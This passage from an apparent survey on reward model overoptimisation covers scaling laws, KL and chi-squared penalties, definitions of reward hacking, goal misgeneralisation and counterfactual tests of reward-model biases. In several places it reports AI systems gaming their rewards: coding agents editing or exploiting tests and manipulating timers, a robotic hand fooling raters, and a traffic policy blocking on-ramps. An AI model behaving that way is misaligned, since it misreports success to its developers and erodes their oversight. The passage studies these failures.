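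KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same decline. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Why does quality fall, instead of merely rising more slowly than the reward? Suppose that the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, this much true quality:

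variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, so the policy improves less than its score does but never gets worse. Noise of this kind can explain the gap between the curves, but not the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns to prefer ever longer answers, even past the point where extra length stops helping. This is plausible, but they did not test it by examining which features the policies had exploited.

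### Tests on newer methods and models

These experiments used GPT-3 models and a gold model that is small by current standards. Later work has kept the general shape of the curve but revised some details.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimisation also occurs in DPO, which uses no separate reward model. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of the KL penalty for each method. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

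With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under the weaker penalties, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held up better. IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two methods. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The results therefore support the rise and fall more than the particular formula.

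The usual explanation for the decline in ordinary RLHF is that the policy writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. DPO never samples new answers during training, so Rafailov and colleagues explain its decline by what the loss leaves undetermined. Suppose the data contain two judgements about one prompt, one preferring answer A to B and the other B to A, and a third possible answer, C, never appears. If the base policy gives A and B equally often, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A policy that gives A and B half the time each has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1 per cent of the time and C the other 98 per cent. The loss therefore doesn't penalise the shift to C, however bad C is. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

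The same study found almost no relation between how accurately DPO or SLiC policies ranked pairs of answers and how good their own summaries were. Accuracy on fixed pairs was therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and, for each one, found the value of N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

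They also derived a ceiling of the same form. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the gain in true quality can be at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The idea is that M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies no more than about σ√(2 log m) above the average. The limit on K comes from a similar argument, since a small divergence leaves little room to be selective. The result assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed, and that whoever chooses the pairs does not know which responses are good.

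Under this formula, the ceiling rises very slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The formula also suggests that developers should let the policy move further as they collect more data, with K growing like log(pM) but no faster.

The experiments give strong evidence that the growth is slow. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99 per cent of the variation in the peaks, while √M explained 80 per cent and M 57 per cent. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker, because log M alone fitted that proxy almost as well. Aouad and colleagues obtained more comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts grew together. They used no human labels, and they applied best-of-N and the reweighting formula to a fixed pool of answers instead of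 training a policy.

### When a KL penalty is enough

Whether a KL penalty prevents overoptimisation depends partly on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed distributions. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a value above s falls more slowly than any exponential function of s. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability is 1/s³, while an exponential distribution is light-tailed.

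"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the rewards of the base policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The proof moves a little probability to very high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above s is 1/s³ for every s above 1. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising this to 1 in 100 adds more than 10 points to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds just as much reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the scores instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, each change would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

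If the heavy tail in the reward comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, a policy can reach arbitrarily high average reward with almost no gain in average quality, because the average of a light-tailed quantity cannot change much when the KL divergence from the base policy is close to zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The result applies to language models if each step of writing simply adds the chosen token to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality.

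Optimisation can give better results when the tails are light. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, that quality has no upper limit, and that the reward has a continuous distribution. Then the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero.

The independence assumption is essential. In the example with content and padding, the error, l + 0.25l², is light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. But heavy padding raises the error while lowering quality, so the two are not independent, and quality eventually falls without limit. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in real reward models probably depend on quality too, and think this is probably why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

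A weaker assumption, that errors average zero at every level of quality, isn't enough. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes large errors in both directions on answers with quality between −1 and 1 and none on the rest. If a developer accepts only answers that score above a very high threshold, almost all the accepted answers will be middling ones with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, average quality levels off at no more than about 1.

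The team tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, had heavy-tailed scores. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model. The larger model's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. The team also used a search algorithm to find inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. This is reasonable evidence that neither model had a heavy tail that was easy to reach, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

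Developers can therefore rule out catastrophic Goodhart by limiting how high scores can go, and nobody has shown that it explains failures in practice. The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and training might never find them. Dependence between error and quality is a more ordinary problem, but it is enough to produce the hump-shaped curves.

### Low average error and a different penalty

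Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on a test set. This average can be low even when the model makes a rare, large mistake, which optimisation can then make common. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the base policy's answers have a quality of 0 and receive the correct score of 0. The remaining answer has a quality of −1 but receives a score of 10. The average error is only 0.011. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the weight of the bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and gives that answer 96 per cent of the time.

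This policy has high regret, meaning its quality is far below the best available, even though the reward model has low error. Lamparth and colleagues cite Fluri and colleagues (2025) among several groups who have described versions of this gap between the answers developers test a reward model on and the answers a policy gives after optimisation.

A low enough error limits the damage, but how low it must be depends on how strongly the developer means to optimise. If the highest and lowest scores differ by R, the best policy can multiply the probability of any answer by at most exp(R/β), so the average size of the error can grow by at most that factor. With R = 10 and β = 1, the factor is about 22,000, and keeping the average error below 0.1 after optimisation would require an error below 0.000005 beforehand. With β = 5, the factor is only 7.4, and the bad answer in the example appears less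 than 1 per cent of the time.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume instead that proxy reward and true reward are positively correlated on the base policy's behaviour, and they define reward hacking in terms of this correlation. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. They recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over answers from the base policy.

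A short calculation shows why this divergence is useful. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure all gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then consists of ρ times true quality plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality and has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). Moving from one policy to another can change the average of any quantity by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. The remainder can therefore explain only a limited part of the gain in proxy reward, and the rest has to come from quality:

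gain in quality ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

In the example with content and padding, ρ is 2/3 and χ² is exp(2t²) − 1. At t = 0.5, the proxy gains 0.71 standard deviations and the remainder can account for at most 0.60, so quality must have improved. This guarantee holds only up to about t = 0.73, although quality keeps rising until t = 2. The limit is conservative because it has to hold for every pair of rewards with that correlation, including much worse ones.

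The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes rare answers common. At t = 2, the KL divergence in the example is 4 and the chi-squared divergence is almost 3,000. Under a chi-squared penalty, an answer's probability therefore grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. A chi-squared coefficient of 0.5 matches a KL penalty of 1 for small changes. With that coefficient, the best policy multiplies the probability of the answer with a quality of −1 and a score of 10 by about 11 instead of about 22,000, and gives that answer 1.1 per cent of the time.

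Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan apply the penalty to occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. This matters for agents whose actions affect what they face next. A chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt doesn't affect which prompts it gets, so the only choice left is between KL and chi-squared. They compared the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. Penalties on occupancy measures gave a higher true reward in all the environments. The chi-squared penalty often gave a higher true reward than the KL penalty, and its results tended to depend less on the exact size of the penalty.

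This result is hard to apply mainly because the right penalty depends on how well the reward correlates with true quality, which developers can only estimate. The correlation may also be strong across all prompts combined but weak or negative on some of them, such as questions about popular misconceptions.

### When an imperfect reward still improves quality

Under the reweighting formula, as the optimisation strength t = 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and reward among the current policy's answers. Further optimisation therefore improves quality only as long as higher-scoring answers still tend to be better. In the example with content and padding, this covariance is 1 − 0.5t, so average quality rises until t = 2 and then falls. Shapira and colleagues use a similar covariance to predict when training increases sycophancy.

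A positive correlation between reward and quality on the base policy's answers therefore guarantees only that a small amount of optimisation will help. Developers need to measure quality again on the policy's current answers to know whether more optimisation would help.

How far optimisation can usefully go depends on how much harm the errors do. If padding did no harm, quality in the example would rise by t without limit, even though half of every gain in reward came from padding. If padding does the same harm as before, but a better reward model gives it a weight of w, the proxy is q + wl and quality changes by t − 0.25w²t². Quality then peaks at an optimisation strength of t = 2/w², where the gain is 1/w². Halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 moves the peak from t = 2 to t = 8 and raises the gain there from 1 to 4. A reward model can therefore be useful long before it is free of bias, provided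 that the developer stops optimising in time.

The training data also affect where the peak lies. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, extra labels made harder search improve results on the drawer task but not on the plate task. Developers can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score is higher by b × d × log k than if it had covered the distance in one stage. Four stages would add about 1.4 × b × d. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. It also leaves the a term unchanged, so new comparisons would slow the decline without removing the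 part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

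## Reward misgeneralisation and reward hacking compared

Reward misgeneralisation is a fault in a learned reward, while reward hacking happens when a policy exploits a faulty reward. In the 80-in-100 example, the reward model that scored answers only by length was faulty as soon as its training ended, even if the developer never used it. Anyone could have found the fault by giving it pairs in which the shorter answer was correct. Reward hacking can't happen until somebody trains a policy on the scores or uses them to select answers.

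Reward hacking doesn't require a learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed, because higher average speed means shorter commutes when people drive normally. The trained policy blocks the on-ramps with its cars. Traffic already on the highway then moves freely and average speed rises, while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. The reward was not fitted to data, so the failure involves no reward misgeneralisation.

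A misgeneralised reward can also do harm without any hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. Suppose a policy's answers score 0.1 on average, the best possible answer scores 1, and the reward model mistakenly gives a worthless answer 0.5. A policy that maximised the reward would still give the best answer every time. But the worthless answer scores well above the current average, so training can make it more probable and then stall near it for a long time. The mistake slows the policy's improvement, although the policy never ends up preferring the worthless answer.

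### Faults in the labels, the reward and the policy

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide the problems with reward models into misspecification, misgeneralisation and hacking. They use misspecification to mean that the reward model could not represent what people want even if it fitted the data well. One person's preferences depend on context that the text does not record, and different people want different things. They cite agreement rates between 63 and 77 per cent, both among annotators and between annotators and researchers. If two thirds of raters like brief answers and one third like detailed ones, a single reward model will favour brief answers for everybody.

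They classify raters' own mistakes separately, as problems with human feedback, but many other writers also call a reward misspecified when it accurately reproduces bad judgements. In both usages, the error exists before the reward model generalises to anything new.

According to Casper and colleagues, a reward model can misgeneralise even when every label is correct and the data are unlimited. Reward hacking happens later, when a policy optimises a reward that is imperfect for any reason. They class both as fundamental problems, meaning that a full solution would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They consider careless mistakes by raters tractable because better procedures can reduce them.

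### Two formal definitions of hacking

"The policy gains reward at the expense of quality" leaves open what to compare the policy with. The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

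J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's reward are unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

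Even the unhackable pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy and gives the owner 0.5 points. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy but gives the owner 1 point. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies under consideration include all those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

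Language models sample their answers at random, so the theorem implies that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be hackable. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, with true qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and that a reward model scores them 0, 1.1 and 2. It ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average score of 1.10 and an average quality of 1. A policy that gives the best answer 52 per cent of the time and the worst answer 48 per cent of the time has an average score and an average quality of 1.04. The reward model therefore scores the first policy higher, although the second gives better answers on average.

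Hackability is therefore a very weak criticism, since it applies to almost every learned reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition also counts a proxy as hackable if it undervalues excellent behaviour, even though training is unlikely to find that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues expect future work to consider how likely training is to reach a given policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a developer cannot tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy will be good, bad or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

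Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that would pick out actual failures. They had two requirements. The proxy must have been reasonable in the first place, since nobody would say that a policy had hacked a reward that was simply the true reward with its sign reversed. There must also be a threshold below which performance counts as a failure, because a mediocre result is not necessarily hacking. The base policy supplies both. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

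J₁(π) < J₁(π₀)

They tested the definition in five environments, including RLHF, where a large reward model stood in for true quality and a smaller one served as the proxy. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced the true reward to below the base policy's level. In the RLHF experiment, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With the best KL penalty, it rose slightly from 16.4 to 16.8, so that policy was not hacking by their definition.

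The two definitions give different results for the example with content and padding, in which quality peaked at an optimisation strength of 2 and was back at its starting level by 4. The rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense from the outset, because they rank the policies at strengths 2 and 4 in opposite orders. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, hacking begins only after strength 4. A developer who went from 2 to 3 would have made the answers worse in pursuit of reward, but the policy would still be better than the starting one. Many people would call this hacking, but it does not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

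Their definition also, oddly, excludes some failures because it requires the proxy to be reasonable. On the questions about popular misconceptions, the longer answer was correct in only 20 per cent of pairs, so a reward for length correlates negatively with correctness. If a developer trained a policy on those questions alone, its answers could get much worse, but this would not count as hacking because the reward was never a reasonable proxy there. The definition still has the advantage that a developer can apply it with two measurements of quality, one before training and one after.

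### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example, from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

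The team then tested the trained agent on levels where the coin was placed at random. It still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. Further tests supported this explanation over the possibility that the agent was heading for the wall.

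Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often. But a few counterexamples don't always have such a large effect. In a maze game, the team trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, and then varied its position within a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the policy must still be capable of pursuing the intended goal, which excludes plain incompetence. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that always did so. When the team replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and received repeated penalties. The agent could see these penalties, and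 the reward was correct throughout.

Goal misgeneralisation and reward misgeneralisation are the same kind of mistake, made by different learners. Suppose a developer trained a reward model on comparisons of CoinRun games in which the coin was always at the right. The reward model might learn to score movement to the right, and a policy trained on its scores would then run past the coin even if it had practised with coins in random places. This policy would behave just like Langosco and colleagues' agent. To tell the two cases apart, the developer could use the reward model to score two games, one in which the player takes a coin on the left and one in which the player runs past it. If running past the coin scores higher, the fault is in the reward, but if taking it does, the reward is right about this case and the policy has learned something else.

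It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot's policy has misgeneralised or its reward model was wrong. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT as a case of goal misgeneralisation, with "be informative, even when harmful" as the unintended goal. But InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when they judged the training comparisons, so its reward model may have favoured informative answers to harmful requests too. In that case, the policy would have learned the behaviour it was rewarded for. The distinction hardly makes sense under DPO, because the policy and the implicit reward share the same parameters.

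### Four cases

The four failures below can all produce high scores and poor results, but a developer would look for the error in a different place for each one.

| Case | Where the error sits | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are correct, but the reward model learns that longer answers win | In the reward model (misgeneralisation) | Its scores on pairs in which the shorter answer is correct |
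| Raters prefer answers that flatter the user | In the labels (misspecification) | New judgements of the same pairs by people with the relevant expertise and no stake in the flattery |
| A policy finds nonsense text that the reward model scores highly | In the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text, which the policy exploits (misgeneralisation, then hacking) | People reading the optimised policy's highest-scoring answers |
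| A coding agent earns reward in training by editing its tests | In the training environment, which lets the agent change the tests (hacking without a learned reward) | A record of changed files, or a run of the agent's code against an untouched copy of the tests |

A routine accuracy test would miss most of these errors. If the held-out labels come from the same raters, they also favour flattery, so a reward model that has learned to reward flattery will do well on them. The nonsense text may not resemble anything in the test set. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without a KL penalty often end up producing such text.

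Reward hacking in coding also occurs in practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews reports from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which frontier models exploited visible tests, copied cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance. It also cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6 per cent of the time, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The difference suggests that this training encouraged the behaviour, but the evidence comes from one model family and one benchmark.

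### The dispute over terms

Writers disagree about how much "reward hacking" should cover. Even the paper by Skalse and colleagues has circulated under two titles, one with "reward hacking" and the other with "reward gaming". Wang and colleagues use the term very broadly. They describe goal misgeneralisation as one of several synonymous or closely related names for the same weakness, and sort hacking into four levels by what the policy exploits:

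- **Surface features**, such as length or agreement with the user.
- **Shortcuts in reasoning**, such as an invented derivation attached to a guessed answer.
- **The evaluator**, for instance through the known biases of an AI judge.
- **The environment**, as when an agent rewrites its tests.

Their main argument for a single term is that every level has the same cause. Developers compress a complicated aim into a simple score, and optimisation produces behaviour that scores as well as the intended behaviour without meeting the aim. They also cite evidence that policies which learn one shortcut can go on to more serious misbehaviour, including deception. If so, a developer who sees padded answers has some reason to worry about edited tests too, and separate names could hide the connection.

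This is a reasonable argument for studying the policy's behaviours together, but a weaker one for including goal misgeneralisation. Wang and colleagues say that, at its core, reward hacking maximises the proxy reward while degrading the intended objective. Neither agent maximised its reward, since the CoinRun agent ran past the coin in the test levels and missed the reward, and the sphere-visiting agent even accumulated penalties.

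Those who prefer narrower terms argue that different problems need different fixes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which developers have to rewrite, from loopholes in the environment, which they have to close, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* instead separates exploiting a misspecified reward, where training reinforces bad behaviour because it scores well, from task gaming, where a model cheats on a task given in a prompt.

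The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other. Suppose that a coding agent never had a chance to edit its tests in training, and first does so when a customer asks it to fix a program. No faulty reward ever reinforced this behaviour. A comment on *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests that training on a sound reward may have taught the model to be persistent, and that this persistence generalised badly. If so, locking the test files during training, the obvious remedy for the fourth case in the table, would have made no difference.

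Comparisons in which the shorter answer is correct can stop a reward model from favouring length if the raters are accurate, but collecting more labels does not help if the raters like flattery. The narrower terms are therefore more useful to anyone repairing a system, provided that a report of reward hacking also names the fault that the policy exploited.

### When the policy's answers become training data

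Developers often repeat the process of collecting labels, training a reward model and training a policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines this setting. In the second round, labellers can be comparing outputs from the policy that has just learned to exploit the first reward model.

This can correct a misgeneralised reward. In the length-only example, where raters always pick the correct answer, a policy trained on the reward model's scores pads right and wrong answers alike. Suppose the longer answer is therefore correct in only half of the new pairs. By hacking the first reward model, the policy has produced the comparisons missing from the original data, and a length-only reward model trained on the new pairs gives length no weight, just as if the developer had rebalanced the data.

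But suppose the policy has padded every answer to the same length. The new pairs then contain no information about length, so the training loss is the same whatever weight the reward model gives length. If the developer continues training the old reward model on these pairs, the weight stays at 1.39. Casper and colleagues warn that features the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, features it underrates disappear, and errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing alternatives. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots.

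If the raters like padding, each new reward model repeats the error. In the example with content and padding, suppose the developer runs four rounds at a strength of 1, measuring the KL penalty in each round from the previous round's policy. If every reward model gives padding the same weight as content, the four rounds have the same effect as one round at a strength of 4, and quality does not improve. If the reward models give padding no weight from the second round onwards, the policy keeps its existing padding but continues to improve its content, and quality rises by 3.75 points.

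When raters judge the policy's outputs over repeated rounds, hacking can also cause errors in the labels. Casper and colleagues describe a project that used human judgements of two-dimensional images to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, and the raters couldn't tell the difference. Their approval then went into the training data as if the hand had succeeded. If a reward model fitted these labels correctly, its error would be misspecification, even though the policy's behaviour had caused the labels to be wrong.

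Over several rounds, it may be impossible to say whether the reward model or the policy went wrong first. Researchers can still identify where an error is at a given moment, and its location determines the remedy. The raters of the robotic hand needed a second camera angle, because more judgements from the first angle would have contained the same mistake.

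## How to test which features a reward model rewards

A reward model outputs a score without a reason, so finding out whether it rewards length or jargon requires a test. The obvious test, comparing the average scores of answers with and without the feature, measures only a correlation. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one. If 80 per cent of the long answers in the test set are correct but only 40 per cent of the short ones are, long answers will score 0.4 points higher on average, even though length has no effect on the score.

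To find out whether length itself raises the score, a tester has to change the length of an answer and leave everything else alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a feature as

average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

where y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature. If nothing else differs between the two, nothing else can explain a difference in score. Datasets almost never contain both versions, so somebody has to write the missing one. The result is called a counterfactual pair.

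### Rewriting each answer twice

A language model can write the missing versions cheaply, but it tends to change other things too. When Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to alter one feature of a film review and nothing else, it nearly always corrected the typos as well. A comparison between the original and the rewrite would then include the effect of better spelling. Their method avoids this by leaving the original's score out of the comparison:

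1. Label each answer as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the feature and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the new version so that the feature returns to its original state.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all the answers.

The typos are missing from both rewrites, so they no longer affect the difference.

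To check the method, the team chose a feature that should not matter, whether a review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great" and the second with "It was great", and both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the team added, while the simple average and the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

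Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature. Typo correction fits the first assumption well, because GPT-4o corrects typos in either direction. Length fits it less clearly, because a language model has to add content to lengthen an answer and cut content to shorten it. If the added content is useful facts, the estimate will include their value in the effect of length.

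On several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects than simple averages for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple averages. This difference is good evidence that simple averages are misleading, though the problem with added facts leaves the exact size of the length effect uncertain.

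### Skew and miscalibration

A feature can raise the score for a good reason. People may also prefer an answer with bullet points, in which case a reward model that favours them is doing its job. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore asked people to judge the same counterfactual pairs as the reward models. They used two measures:

- **Skew rate** is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature.
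- **Miscalibration rate** is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human judges prefer different versions.

Here are five invented pairs, each with a plain version and one full of jargon.

| Invented pair | Score of plain version | Score of jargon version | Reward model prefers | Human majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | Jargon | Plain |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Jargon | Jargon |
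| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | Plain | Plain |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Jargon | Plain |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | Plain | Jargon |

The reward model prefers jargon in three pairs out of five, so its skew rate is 60 per cent. The human skew rate is 40 per cent. The reward model and the human majority disagree on pairs 1, 4 and 5, so the miscalibration rate is also 60 per cent.

The ideal skew rate is the human one, not 50 per cent, but matching it isn't enough. If the reward model had preferred the plain version in pair 4, its skew rate would have been 40 per cent, the same as people's, but it would still have disagreed with them on pairs 1 and 5. The skew rate also ignores the size of the score differences. In the table, jargon raises the score by only 0.06 points on average, because the losses in pairs 3 and 5 nearly cancel the gains. The size of the scores affects what a policy learns under a KL penalty, so a tester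 should also report the average difference.

### Five features, four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the team generated questions in which the user expresses an opinion. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote them twice, following Reber and colleagues' method, and three people judged each pair.

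The team tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same set of comparisons from the developer Skywork. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

The reward models' strongest preference was for structure, which they chose in 89.5 per cent of pairs. People chose lists about as often, and the models and people disagreed least on this feature, in roughly 15 per cent of pairs. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They preferred the version with jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. Because 47.5 per cent is close to half, the reward models would have seemed almost neutral about jargon without the human comparison, though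 they chose it more than twice as often as people did.

The reward models also preferred the vague version in about 61 per cent of pairs. They disagreed with people more than half the time on both jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. They chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did. The AI judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

### Why training choices and controlled choices differ

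To see where these preferences might come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. They then measured how well the difference in each feature predicted choices on the controlled pairs. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

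Raters can choose the answer with jargon in most ordinary training pairs and still dislike jargon. Suppose raters always choose the better-informed answer, and choose the plainer one if both are equally informed. In 100 training pairs where only one answer uses jargon, that answer is better informed in 54, worse informed in 26 and equally informed in 20, so it wins 54 times. In a controlled pair, both versions contain the same information, so raters would always choose the plainer one. A reward model that had learned to use jargon as a sign of knowledge would still prefer the version with jargon.

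This explanation fits jargon best. People liked structure in both settings, and their choices correlated with length, vagueness and sycophancy about as strongly in one setting as in the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more once it is isolated. Different people judged the two sets of answers, so differences in taste may also have contributed.

The results for jargon are good evidence of misgeneralisation, because the reward models favoured something that people rejected when the content was equal. They are weaker evidence that the training data caused it, because the imbalance in the data is small (54.4 to 45.6) and part of the preference may come from the pretrained models.

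### Finding features that nobody has named

Counterfactual pairs can test only features that somebody has thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search for features in preference data automatically. For each comparison, they convert both answers into embeddings (lists of numbers representing the text) and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, on these differences. The network has 32 features, of which about four are active for a given pair.

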